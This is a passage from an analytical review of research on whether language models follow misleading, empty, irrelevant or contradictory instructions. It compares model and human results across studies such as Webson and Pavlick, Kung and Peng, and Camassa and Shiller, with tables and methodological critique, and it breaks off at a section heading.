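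The control items help rule out the possibility that people scored low because they couldn't do NLI. The 384 people who got both NLI controls right had a median of 29% with misleading templates, almost the same as everyone else. Among the 238 who got both of the other controls right, the median was 0%. This second result is somewhat circular, because the experimenters had also chosen those control items so that the instructed task and NLI had opposite answers, and the people who got them right were therefore those who follow instructions literally. More than half of the participants got at least one of these items wrong, so many people either found the tasks difficult or slipped into doing NLI. How closely people followed the instructions also varied between templates, and with one misleading template they scored 77% on NLI.

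The models differed more than the paper's summary suggests. Here is how often each model gave the NLI answer to the 50 misleading items.

| Model | NLI answers out of 50 | Range across the ten templates |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 38 | 60–100% |
| T0++ | 29 | 0–100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26 | 0–80% |
| GPT-4 | 19 | 0–100% |

Flipping a coin would give a total of 25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, while a competent model that followed the instructions would have a total close to zero. Only Flan-T5 is clearly doing NLI against instructions, perhaps because it was trained on NLI. Webson and colleagues describe T0++ and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 as inclined to do NLI whatever the instruction, but guessing could also explain their totals. Neither model followed the instructions consistently, although both did well at NLI when asked to do it.

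GPT-4's median is close to people's, and Webson and colleagues call its behaviour more human-like, though with high variance. The model never gave the NLI answer with four of the ten templates and always gave it with two. With one of those two, the question about whether the texts have the same meaning, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on NLI, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%, and people scored 0%.

Since all five hypotheses in that template follow from their premises, GPT-4 must have answered "yes" each time. It may have been doing NLI, or it may have interpreted "the same meaning" loosely enough to cover a sentence that repeats one detail of a paragraph. Either way, its answers would be wrong for someone who wanted to know whether the texts were equivalent.

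Ordinary mistakes also explain less of a 30% score for GPT-4 than for people. GPT-4 made mistakes on only about 8% of the instructive items, so if it had always followed the instructions and made mistakes at the same rate, it would have scored about 8%. Webson and colleagues suggest that more training, better data or human feedback could explain why it followed instructions more closely than the other models did. They can't tell which, because OpenAI had published so little about how it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

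People also did much better than models in a different test of contrary instructions. Jang, Ye and Seo (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, added a negation to the instructions for nine tasks and found that larger models scored worse than smaller ones. Webson and colleagues note that the human scores came from 13-year-olds. Both comparisons used models now several generations old, so neither measures how current models compare with people. Farajidizaji and Raina have since run conflict tests on newer, small models.

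### NLI as a default task

Webson and colleagues suggest that people succeeded with irrelevant instructions because they treat NLI as a kind of default task. People's scores varied much less across irrelevant templates than the models' scores did, which fits this idea.

This explanation limits how far the result applies. Suppose the prompt were one film review followed by the remark about zoning. "Yes" could mean that the review is positive, that the film is a comedy or that the reviewer recommends it. People might do badly here, and it would then be harder to defend a model that always judged the sentiment on the grounds that people do the same. Webson and colleagues accept that someone should repeat the experiment with other tasks. The result may also depend on the easy, hand-picked pairs, since people may find the relation between the two texts harder to spot when the inference is more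 subtle.

Webson and colleagues argue that using NLI strengthens their conclusion about misleading instructions. If NLI is the natural thing to do with two texts, it should be the hardest task to set aside, yet people set it aside when the instruction asked for something else. The argument is a good one for people, but using NLI weakens the conclusion about models, because a model that defaults to NLI despite a misleading instruction might still follow an instruction that competes with a weaker habit.

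Some of the workers may also have learned this default from earlier language studies on the same site. Webson and colleagues compared a pilot of 29 people who had never taken part in such studies with an earlier pilot of 67 unscreened people. The newcomers did better at NLI with proper instructions and far worse with misleading ones, so they seem to have followed the instructions more closely. Webson and colleagues considered the pilots inconclusive and kept experienced workers in the main study. If the difference is real, the main study underestimates how closely people follow instructions.

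### People who see more than one example

The main study tested only zero-shot behaviour, while most of the original evidence came from models trained on labelled examples. For a rough comparison, Webson and colleagues ran the student pilot, in which 13 undergraduates each answered 32 items with a single template. Eight of them learned after every item whether their answer matched the NLI label, whatever the instruction had asked. The other five got no feedback.

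The students given irrelevant instructions did almost as well as the one given a proper instruction, who got everything right, and feedback made practically no difference to them. Feedback made a large difference with the paraphrase instruction. The student judged paraphrases without it and scored much lower on NLI, but with feedback soon switched to NLI and worked out that the second text didn't need to cover every major detail of the first.

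The grammar question produced stranger behaviour. One student who got feedback couldn't reconcile the feedback with the question, relied on gut reactions and scored much lower. Another concluded that the question should be whether the statement is true given the paragraph. Some students without feedback grew suspicious because nearly every sentence was grammatical. They began to count a sentence as grammatically correct only if the passage supported it, and so moved towards NLI without being told to.

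Each combination of template and feedback had only one or two students, so these results are largely anecdotal. But they weaken part of the case against the models. A person who sees labels that contradict the instruction may reasonably trust the labels, so a model that learns NLI from labelled examples under a misleading template isn't clearly behaving differently from a person. Webson and colleagues accept that instruction-tuned models largely match people in this setting. Success with misleading instructions is therefore evidence of a defect mainly when the model has seen no examples and has only the instruction to follow.

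## Empty and unrelated instructions in instruction-tuned models

Developers train models on instructions to get them to follow new ones. If this works, a model should gain little from training on instructions without their content. Kung and Peng (2023) tested this in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* by removing most of the content from the instructions before training. Their models are small and old by now, but the experiment is still useful because it changed the training, while most studies change only the prompt.

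### Training with the content removed

Kung and Peng trained the 770-million-parameter T5 on 756 English tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each task has a written definition and a set of demonstrations, some correct and some deliberately incorrect. In ordinary instruction tuning, the model is trained to produce the right answer from the definition, one or two correct demonstrations and a new input.

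Kung and Peng's "simplified" definitions keep only the label space. For example, one task presents a story with two possible middles and asks which one, 1 or 2, makes the story incoherent. Its simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." Free-text tasks have no labels to list, so their simplified definitions are blank. "Delusive" demonstrations have inputs and outputs of the right kind, but each output is wrong for its input. The model was still trained to produce correct answers.

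Kung and Peng scored classification by exact match with the right label, and free text by Rouge-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the sequence of words in an output matches a reference answer. Models trained and tested with simplified definitions scored almost the same as models with full ones, on both kinds of task and with 10 to 800 training items per task. Training with delusive demonstrations barely hurt performance with up to 50 items per task, and hurt it slightly with 200. Across all tasks, training on the altered instructions still raised T5's Rouge-L score from 22 before instruction tuning to 46.

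Kung and Peng conclude that models may gain from instruction tuning by learning superficial patterns, such as the format of the answers, without using the instructions as people do. But in the experiment on definitions, every prompt also contained two correct demonstrations, which may have made the definitions redundant. Someone who sees "soda : can. water : ?" with the answer "bottle" doesn't need a definition to know that the task is about containers.

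Each model was also tested with the same kind of definition it was trained on. A model trained only on blank or simplified definitions has to learn to rely on the demonstrations, so its success is not evidence that a model trained on full definitions ignores them.

In one task the full definition did make a difference, though it isn't clear why. The model had to decide what a number in a text refers to, using labels such as YEAR, AGE and REFERENCE. It had to complete the REFERENCE label with words from the text. REFERENCE was the right category for 94% of the test items. The model trained on full definitions chose it 55% of the time, and the model trained on simplified ones 4%. Neither model ever completed the label correctly, but the one trained on full definitions got far more partial credit in Rouge-L. Kung and Peng suspect that it chose REFERENCE so often because the full definition repeats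 the word eight times. However, the definition also gives REFERENCE priority over every other label, so the model may have been following that instruction.

### Gains from learning the answer format

To find out where the gains came from, Kung and Peng compared the models with a baseline that guesses at random among each classification task's possible labels.

| | Answers within the label space | Exact match |
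|---|---|---|
| T5 before instruction tuning | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 tuned on 1 item per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random guessing among the labels | 100% | 42.6% |

With one training item per task, T5 improved by 30 percentage points, almost exactly what it would have gained by learning to guess among the valid labels. (The 30% in the paper's abstract is this improvement, not a score.) With 200 items per task, exact match rose to 52%, which is 39 points above the untuned model. Guessing could account for about three-quarters of that gain.

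This doesn't prove that the tuned model was guessing, since it could have reached the same average by doing well on some tasks and worse than chance on others. The untuned T5's low score is also a poor measure of what it knew, because a model can lose points for answering in the wrong format. Kung and Peng report that T0 scored 34% on these tasks, worse than guessing, because only 65% of its answers were in the label space. When they forced it to choose among the labels, it scored 51%. A fair estimate of what tuning taught T5 would restrict the untuned model in the same way.

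The tuned models did use the demonstrations in their prompts. When Kung and Peng gave them delusive (wrong) demonstrations at test time, all three models lost accuracy, whether they had trained on correct demonstrations, delusive ones or none. The largest losses, of more than 20 points, were mostly on analogy tasks like the one about containers.

Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 varied instructions. They gave the same model both kinds of definition, without training it further on the task collection. With simplified definitions, it lost 3.4 points on classification. On free-text tasks, where the simplified definition is blank, its Rouge-L score fell from 44.4 to 34.8, even though each prompt still included a demonstration. Alpaca therefore did use the definitions. The loss on classification was probably smaller because the simplified definitions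 still list the labels, which are often enough to suggest the task.

### Random nouns in a description

More recent studies mostly change only the prompt, not the trained model. Their results can support the claim that unrelated wording can help a model or the claim that a model ignores relevant wording, and the two are easy to confuse. The first can be true without the second, since an unrelated sentence might improve the format of a model's answers even if the model would also have followed a clear instruction.

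The experiments in *Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) are mainly evidence for the first claim, although the title suggests the second. Tang and colleagues began with translation between English and German, French or Russian. Each prompt had four demonstrations, two chosen because they shared words with the sentence to translate and two because they shared its syntax. A short heading above each pair described this similarity, and a further line asked the model to translate the sentence that followed. Tang and colleagues then changed the headings. In some prompts they swapped "words" and "syntax", in others they described the demonstrations as different instead of similar, and in others they used random nouns, which produced phrases such as "similar nobody".

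The tests used XGLM, a multilingual base model with 7.5 billion parameters, and Alpaca. On average over the six translation directions, most prompts with headings did better than a plain prompt, whether or not the headings were true. With one selection of demonstrations, Alpaca improved most when the headings contained random nouns. On XGLM, the reversed headings sometimes did better than the correct ones.

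All of these prompts still contained the instruction to translate and four correct translations. The random nouns replaced only an explanation of why someone had picked the demonstrations, which a human translator could also do without. Replacing that explanation is a much smaller change than replacing the instruction itself, so the result can't show that models ignore what users ask for.

The layout of the prompt did seem to matter. When Tang and colleagues removed one or both headings, XGLM no longer did better than with the plain prompt. Alpaca still improved in some cases, but more than half the time the gain was smaller than with two random headings. Tang and colleagues also measured attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a later one. XGLM's weights were mostly no higher for meaningful nouns than for random ones, though in the early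 layers the final token attended more to the first noun when it was meaningful. Attention weights alone don't measure how much a word changed the output, so they are weaker evidence than the translation scores.

They also tested the random headings on nine benchmarks of common sense, logic, arithmetic and hallucination, using three small models (Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct). When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the random headings matched or beat the plain prompt in 25 of the 27 comparisons. The headings made little difference with GPT-3.5, a larger instruction-tuned model.

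Tang and colleagues picked the demonstrations for this second set of prompts at random, so none of the prompts accurately described them. The comparison is therefore between nonsense headings and no headings. Some of the improvement may also come from repairing a bad plain prompt. On questions about dates, Mistral's score with the plain prompt and no written reasoning was too low to show as a bar in the paper's chart. Mistral can do other reasoning tasks, so it probably answered in a form that the scoring rejected.

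### Word salad and the number of demonstrations

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) replaced the words of the task description with random ones, a condition he calls word salad, but kept the demonstrations and the required output format. He tested four instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, with up to 100 demonstrations. The tasks contain as little ordinary language as possible, so that models can't rely on what they already associate with the words. In one, the model judges whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of zeros. In others, it checks a route through a maze or the final balance of a vending machine.

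The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged across the tasks and numbers of demonstrations. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had fully learned a task would score 95%.

| Model | Real description | Word salad | No description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57 | 32 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 43 | 43 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 50 | 39 | 50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 48 | 44 | 50 |

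On these averages, word salad is clearly worse than a real description for every model except Mixtral. It is also no better overall than leaving the description out, although that comparison is slightly unfair because only the word-salad average includes prompts with no demonstrations, some of which scored zero.

However, accuracy with word salad rose fastest as de Wynter added demonstrations, with a slope of 11 per demonstration compared with 4.4 for real descriptions. He concludes that the two become equivalent with enough demonstrations. His criterion is loose, since word salad only has to come within one standard deviation of the comparison prompts, and its standard deviations were around 20 points. The content of the demonstrations did matter. When he also replaced their words in prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, average accuracy was only 23%, largely because of badly formed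 answers.

De Wynter also gives a mathematical reason to expect the description to lose its influence. Let Y be the event that the model labels a new input x correctly, d the description and e₁ to eₖ the demonstrations. Then, in slightly simpler notation than his,

P(Y | d, e₁, …, eₖ, x) ∝ P(d | Y) · P(e₁ | Y) ⋯ P(eₖ | Y) · P(Y) · P(x).

The description contributes one factor and each demonstration contributes another, so the description's share of the total shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. Suppose that the right and wrong answers start out equally likely, that a good description multiplies the odds of the right one by 4, and that each demonstration multiplies them by 1.2. With no demonstrations, the description raises the probability of a right answer from 50% to 80%. With 10 demonstrations, the description raises it from 86% to 96%. With 50, the probability is above 99.9%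 with or without the description.

In this example, the description has the same effect on the odds throughout. It stops improving accuracy once the demonstrations have settled the answer, even though the model still uses it. The formula also assumes that each part of the prompt is separate evidence, while a real description may change how a model interprets the demonstrations. Either way, the word-salad results are evidence that enough demonstrations can replace a description, but not that models ignore a description when they need one. T0++ needed one in Webson and Pavlick's zero-shot test, where it did far worse with irrelevant templates.

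### Unrelated prompts found by search

Webson and Pavlick chose their irrelevant sentences before seeing any scores, whereas Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for unrelated prompts that work well. They had a language model write 24 candidates about topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and told it not to mention the task or give general advice such as to check the answer. A filter rejected candidates containing forbidden words, such as "calculate" for mathematics. They scored the rest on labelled questions, kept the best five, had the model write 24 variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. They then chose the best prompt on a validation set and tested it on new questions.

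The next table gives average accuracy in per cent over seven benchmarks. The general-purpose prompts are standard ones that suit any task, such as a request to reason step by step. PromptWizard searches for a good prompt for a particular benchmark, and that prompt may describe the task.

| Model | Unrelated prompt | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7 | 43.8 | 39.6 |
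| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7 | 37.9 | 34.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8 | 49.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2 | 60.1 | 68.0 |

Only Qwen3.5-27B did better with the unrelated prompts than with both alternatives. The other three models did slightly worse with them than with the better alternative. This is still striking because Batorski and colleagues found the prompts no closer in meaning to the tasks than random text. But each model also received the full question, and the prompts still required it to answer directly.

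Format may also partly explain why the unrelated prompts did better on the largest model. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% with PromptWizard's prompts, while the much smaller OLMo-3-7B scored 89%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic, so its answers may have been incomplete or hard to score. The unrelated prompts raised its score to 92%.

Batorski and colleagues also searched for gibberish prompts, mostly meaningless strings with just enough English to specify the output format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55% with gibberish prompts, 54% with readable but unrelated prompts, and 41% with the best general-purpose prompt. The words in the readable prompts therefore seem to have contributed little to the gain.

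In another experiment, the words did matter. Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts on themes of being first that would make a model choose option A whatever the question. Qwen3.5-27B chose A on GPQA more than 99% of the time with these prompts, but only 57% with gibberish. The prompts never mentioned the answer options, so they were unrelated to the questions, but the model seems to have picked up their meaning.

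The same model responded strongly to direct commands. When told always to give an even number on GSM8K, it did so 90% of the time, compared with 69% under the best unrelated prompt. The figures were 66% and 15% for prime numbers, and 78% and 18% for numbers below 10. Batorski and colleagues write that direct commands were usually weaker than unrelated prompts on these three tests, but their results split evenly across the four models. Direct commands were stronger in all six comparisons on the two larger models and weaker in all six on the two smaller ones. An unrelated prompt can therefore raise the accuracy of a model that also follows relevant wording closely.

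Unrelated wording can also lower accuracy. The prompts that the search found for OLMo-3-7B on medical exam questions cut its accuracy on GSM8K to 14%, while the unrelated prompts found on GSM8K itself gave 90%. Whether an irrelevant prompt works as well as a relevant one can therefore depend heavily on which irrelevant prompt an experimenter tries.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

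Many of these comparisons rely on average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. With irrelevant text added to the prompt, it gets 6 of those 80 wrong but 6 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, although 12 answers have changed between right and wrong. Other answers may have changed from one wrong option to another.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found that this happens in current models. They strung together made-up words of random letters into passages of about 10,000 tokens and placed a passage before each question. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. Each model answered every question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one, twice with each of ten passages.

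For question i, let Δᵢ be its accuracy with the passages minus its accuracy without them. The ordinary comparison of averages uses the mean of Δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues add two measures that don't let them cancel. With N questions,

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N,

and worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lost most. In the example of 100 questions, if each answer is always right or always wrong, the mean change is 0 and the instability is 12%. The worst tenth consists of the 6 lost questions and 4 others that didn't change, so the worst-tail degradation is 60%.

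Some answers would change even if the model were run twice on the same prompt, because its output is partly random. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect from the runs without a passage and subtracted it. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, in percentage points except for the first column.

| Model | Accuracy without passages | Mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
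|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. Its average accuracy didn't change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by about 20 points. In other cases, the average did change. Meaningless passages raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, by 5.9 points.

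The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, so badly written questions can't be the whole explanation. A model's accuracy was somewhat more likely to change on questions it had already answered inconsistently, but this inconsistency didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. Even 10 tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect. Random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions also changed answers, with some overlap in which answers changed. Reasoning reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

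A model's average score can stay the same even when its answers change, so an unchanged average does not show that the model ignores wording. In Webson and Pavlick's few-shot test, for example, the 11-billion-parameter T0 scored almost the same with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. It may have given nearly the same answers to all 277 pairs, or it may have got different pairs right with each kind of template. Kung and Peng's models could likewise have reached equal scores by succeeding on different tasks. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to compare the answers item by item and check whether they differ more between the two prompts than between two runs of the same prompt.

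A changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the meaning of the wording either, since the made-up words have no meaning and still changed answers. Zhang and colleagues also left every question intact and added text before it, so they didn't test whether models ignore relevant instructions. Equal averages do support the more modest claim that the better instruction didn't improve overall accuracy on that set of questions. This is useful to someone choosing a prompt for thousands of similar items, but much less so to someone who needs one particular answer to be right.

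Zhang and colleagues also found that instability increased after post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning, in the models they compared, even though this stage might be expected to teach a model to disregard text unrelated to the question. On MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro, instability was 3.7 points for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 6.3 for the post-trained version. For Gemma 4 12B, worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Post-training includes more than instruction tuning, but in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published versions from each stage, instability already rose substantially at the first step, training on example responses.

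## Instructions that ask for something other than the usual answer

Conflict tests avoid the ambiguity of an unchanged score. Farajidizaji and Raina ran such tests in July 2026 on five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

### Wrong options, opposite sentiments and doubled answers

The models did three kinds of task, with three datasets for each. On multiple-choice questions, the altered instruction asked for an incorrect option. On sentiment tasks, it asked for the opposite of the true sentiment, and on arithmetic word problems, it asked for twice the correct answer. Farajidizaji and Raina wrote three wordings of each instruction and kept the rest of the prompt the same. One altered wording for the multiple-choice questions was "Intentionally select an incorrect option for the question."

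The paper's main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate, the share of correctly answered items for which the model gives the same answer under the altered instruction. On RACE-Middle, a reading test for schoolchildren with 1,436 questions, the 27B model chose the right option for about 1,364 questions when asked for it. When asked for a wrong option, it still chose the right one for about 57 of those 1,364, a failure rate of 4%. The 0.8B model answered about 1,007 questions correctly and still gave the right answer to about 964 of them when asked for a wrong one, a failure rate of 96%.

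The table gives the failure rates in per cent, averaged over the three wordings.

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.63 | 83.64 | 30.80 | 15.73 | 1.38 |
| Multi-class Sentiment (short informal texts) | 95.71 | 89.80 | 29.45 | 20.04 | 2.74 |
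| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| Calc-asdiv-a (arithmetic) | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

The smallest model nearly always gave the usual answer on reading and sentiment tasks, and the largest rarely did, but the failure rate didn't fall steadily with size. The 2B model failed more often than the 0.8B model on all three multiple-choice datasets, and the 9B model failed more often than the 4B model on two of the sentiment datasets. On MultiArith, the rate rose from 5% at 9B to 18% at 27B, although the 27B model solved 97% of the problems when asked normally. It solved about 31 of the 180 problems when asked normally but didn't double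 the answer when told to. Farajidizaji and Raina's only explanation is that the model returns to the familiar task.

These instructions have only one sensible reading. Someone told to pick a wrong option on purpose has no reason to pick the right one, and the people Webson and colleagues tested mostly followed instructions that conflicted with the NLI task. The 0.8B model's answers therefore can't be explained as reasonable guesses about an unclear request.

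### Why plain accuracy misleads for weak models

It would be simpler to count how often a model gives the original answer under the altered instruction, whether or not it could do the task. On MultiArith, the 2B model did so for only 3.7% of problems and the 27B model for 17.2%. By this measure the small model looks much more obedient. But it could solve only 5.9% of the problems when asked normally, so it seldom had a correct answer to give. On the problems that each model could solve, the failure rates are 22% and 18%, which puts the larger model slightly ahead. (The 22% is very uncertain, since it comes from about 11 problems per wording.)

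To calculate the failure rate on arithmetic, Farajidizaji and Raina check whether the model returned the original answer, but not whether it returned twice that answer. If the original answer is 12, then 24 and 37 both count as following the instruction. This may partly explain why the 2B model seems to follow the instruction so much more often on arithmetic than on sentiment.

Guessing also produces different failure rates on different tasks. A model that chose at random would fail 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two sentiments. The 9B model's 25% failure rate on RACE-Middle is therefore no better than guessing, while the 27B model's 4% is far better.

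On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9B model wasn't guessing, even though its failure rate averaged 57%. The standard deviation across the three wordings was 47 points, which is possible with that average only if the model failed less than 7% of the time with one wording and more than 65% of the time with each of the other two. It almost always obeyed one request for the opposite sentiment and mostly disregarded two others with the same meaning.

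Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one model family, which makes the sizes comparable, but the results may not hold for other families. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, they switched off the models' reasoning mode and allowed only a single-token answer from a fixed list. One sentiment instruction told the model to determine the correct sentiment and then output the opposite, but the model could not write down the first step. A small model might understand that instruction but be unable to carry out both steps at once.

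### Negated prompts in 2022

The failures of the smallest models resemble an older result. Jang and colleagues took prompts for nine datasets, such as "Generate the correct answer to the following question", and replaced "correct" with "incorrect" or made a similar change. They tested the base models GPT-3 and OPT, in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 items per dataset. Larger models did better with the original prompts and worse with the negated ones, and the average of the two scores stayed near 50%.

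Simple arithmetic explains the pattern that Jang and colleagues describe as inverse scaling. Suppose a model picks the right option for 80% of items, and picks the same options when asked for incorrect ones. It then scores 20% with the negated prompt, and the two scores average 50%. A larger model that disregards the negation in the same way might score 90% and 10%, which also averages 50%. The larger models were better at the task, and all sizes seem to have disregarded the change of wording about equally, so the larger models weren't necessarily worse at following instructions. Jang and colleagues also conclude from the 50% average that the models treated the two prompts as identical.

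The same calculation works for Qwen3.5 on RACE-Middle if a wrong option counts as correct under the altered instruction. The 0.8B model averages 51% and the 2B model 50%, like the 2022 models, while the 27B model averages 95%.

Instruction tuning didn't solve the problem in 2022. T0 and InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, also averaged about 50%. When Jang and colleagues trained small OPT models on negated prompts, the models did better on those but worse on the original prompts, so the average hardly changed. Three 13-year-olds, who answered 50 items with each kind of prompt on three of the tasks, scored 31 points higher than the best method for models. Jang and colleagues suspected that the balance of positive and negative text in the training data caused the problem, and expected it to be especially hard to fix in large models, but the 27B result is evidence against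 that expectation.

In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) told instruction-tuned models which word to output for each class and gave no demonstrations. Some instructions reversed the usual words, for example by asking for "negative" when a film review was positive. Across all kinds of reversed words, including "yes"/"no" and "1"/"0", GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower than with the usual ones. When the reversed words were the class names themselves, GPT-4 did no better than chance on average over the nine datasets, though it still swapped the labels well on some tasks, such as sentiment. Asking for written reasoning lifted GPT-4 and ChatGPT above chance with the reversed class names, but not the weaker models. This supports the suspicion that forcing a single-token answer understates what some models can do.

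### Instructions that modify the answer

An instruction to double the answer requires a model to find the correct answer and then change it. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, tested many such instructions on models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and asked, for example, for the text of the correct option in capitals, spelled backwards, or increased by one if it was a number. The models could write out their reasoning before answering.

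GPT-4o scored 81% when it only had to give the letter of the right option and 77% when it had to give the text. It averaged about 52% with the further instructions. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell from 36% to 3%.

These drops are larger than the largest Qwen3.5 model's failure rates would suggest, but they measure something different because Murthy and colleagues gave credit only for an exact match. If the model must print "Paris" backwards, a botched attempt such as "sirPa" scores the same as "Paris", which disregards the instruction. Spelling backwards is unusually hard for models because they process text in tokens rather than letters. Murthy and colleagues also tried to sort the errors, counting an unaltered answer as a failure to follow the instruction. The most capable models made fewer knowledge errors but still made many instruction-following errors.

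Some of the instructions called for no change to the answer. If the instruction is to add one to a numeric answer and leave any other answer alone, and the answer is "photosynthesis", the correct response is still "photosynthesis". Yet GPT-4o and the other most capable models lost about 10–15% of their accuracy under most of these instructions. A model that ignored the instructions would have lost none. The wording therefore affected answers it did not apply to, which is almost the reverse of the failure in the Qwen3.5 tests.

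### An instruction opposed by earlier answers

So far, the instruction has conflicted only with what the model learned in training. Demonstrations in the prompt can also contradict it. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) built conversations in which the user asks for a certain kind of answer to every question, such as the word "USA". They then inserted between 1 and 50 exchanges in which the assistant appears to have answered "EU" each time and the user moves on without comment. Finally, they asked one more question and let the model answer it.

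In other conversations, the answers required some work. The user might ask for each question in Russian while the inserted answers were in French, or ask for code in JavaScript while the inserted code was in Python. The table shows the percentage of the time that some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all the numbers of inserted answers.

| Model | Fixed words | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
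| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 57 |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |
| Average of all 13 | 27 | 43 |

General ability doesn't explain how the models ranked. With fixed words, models' scores on a hard science benchmark didn't correlate significantly with how often they followed the instruction. Llama 3.3 still followed it 95% of the time after 50 contrary answers, and Camassa and Shiller don't know why.

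What a reasonable person would do is less obvious here. After one answer of "EU", most people would assume it was a slip and say "USA" next. After 43 French translations and no complaint from the user, someone could fairly conclude that French is acceptable, or that "Russian" was a mistake. With reasoning switched on, Hermes-4 wrote out this argument after 43 French answers and then answered in French. The experimenters scored that as a failure, but the model had taken account of the instruction and had an arguable reason for not following it.

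Other results are harder to defend in this way. In one variant, the user asked the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", and every inserted answer was "economics". None of the questions was about economics, so that answer was both forbidden and false. GPT-5.2 without reasoning followed the instruction only 17% of the time. In another variant, the instruction asked for a few sentences of facts on one topic, and the inserted answers gave a few sentences of facts on a different topic. GPT-5.2 followed that instruction 79–94% of the time. If the model were working out what the user now wanted, the length and variety of the inserted answers should matter much less than they did. Camassa and Shiller suggest that a single repeated word triggers a simpler mechanism for copying text.

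Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's rate to 92% on the tasks and 64% with fixed words. (The paper gives its fixed-word rate without reasoning as 10% in one place and 17% in another.) Reasoning also raised Hermes-4's rate from 4% to 60% on the tasks and from 2% to 68% with fixed words. But in one case, Hermes-4's reasoning identified the earlier answers as wrong and concluded that the response should be "USA", yet its final answer was "EU", which doesn't fit any interpretation of what the user wanted.

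The content of the instruction also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when the required sentence was true or friendly, such as "The earth is round", and the inserted answers stated the opposite. When the two sentences were swapped, it followed the instruction 6% of the time. The number and form of the inserted answers were the same in both cases, so the model must have been sensitive to what the sentences meant, but it gave the user's instruction little weight when it went against the model's training.

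If models treat the earlier answers as evidence about the user's wishes, explaining where those answers came from should help. Camassa and Shiller told six models in advance that they would insert the contrary answers, and asked the models to keep to the instruction once the insertions stopped. Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54% and GPT-5.2 from 73% to 90%, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. (These figures don't match those in the table because this test allowed randomness in the answers.) Camassa and Shiller think the fall in Llama 3.3 was probably noise from using only 15 trials per setting, but a 48-point drop is too large for that to be convincing. The average gain was 8 points, with a confidence interval from −25 to +41, so the results don't show that the explanation helps models in general.

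### A rule followed by one sentence

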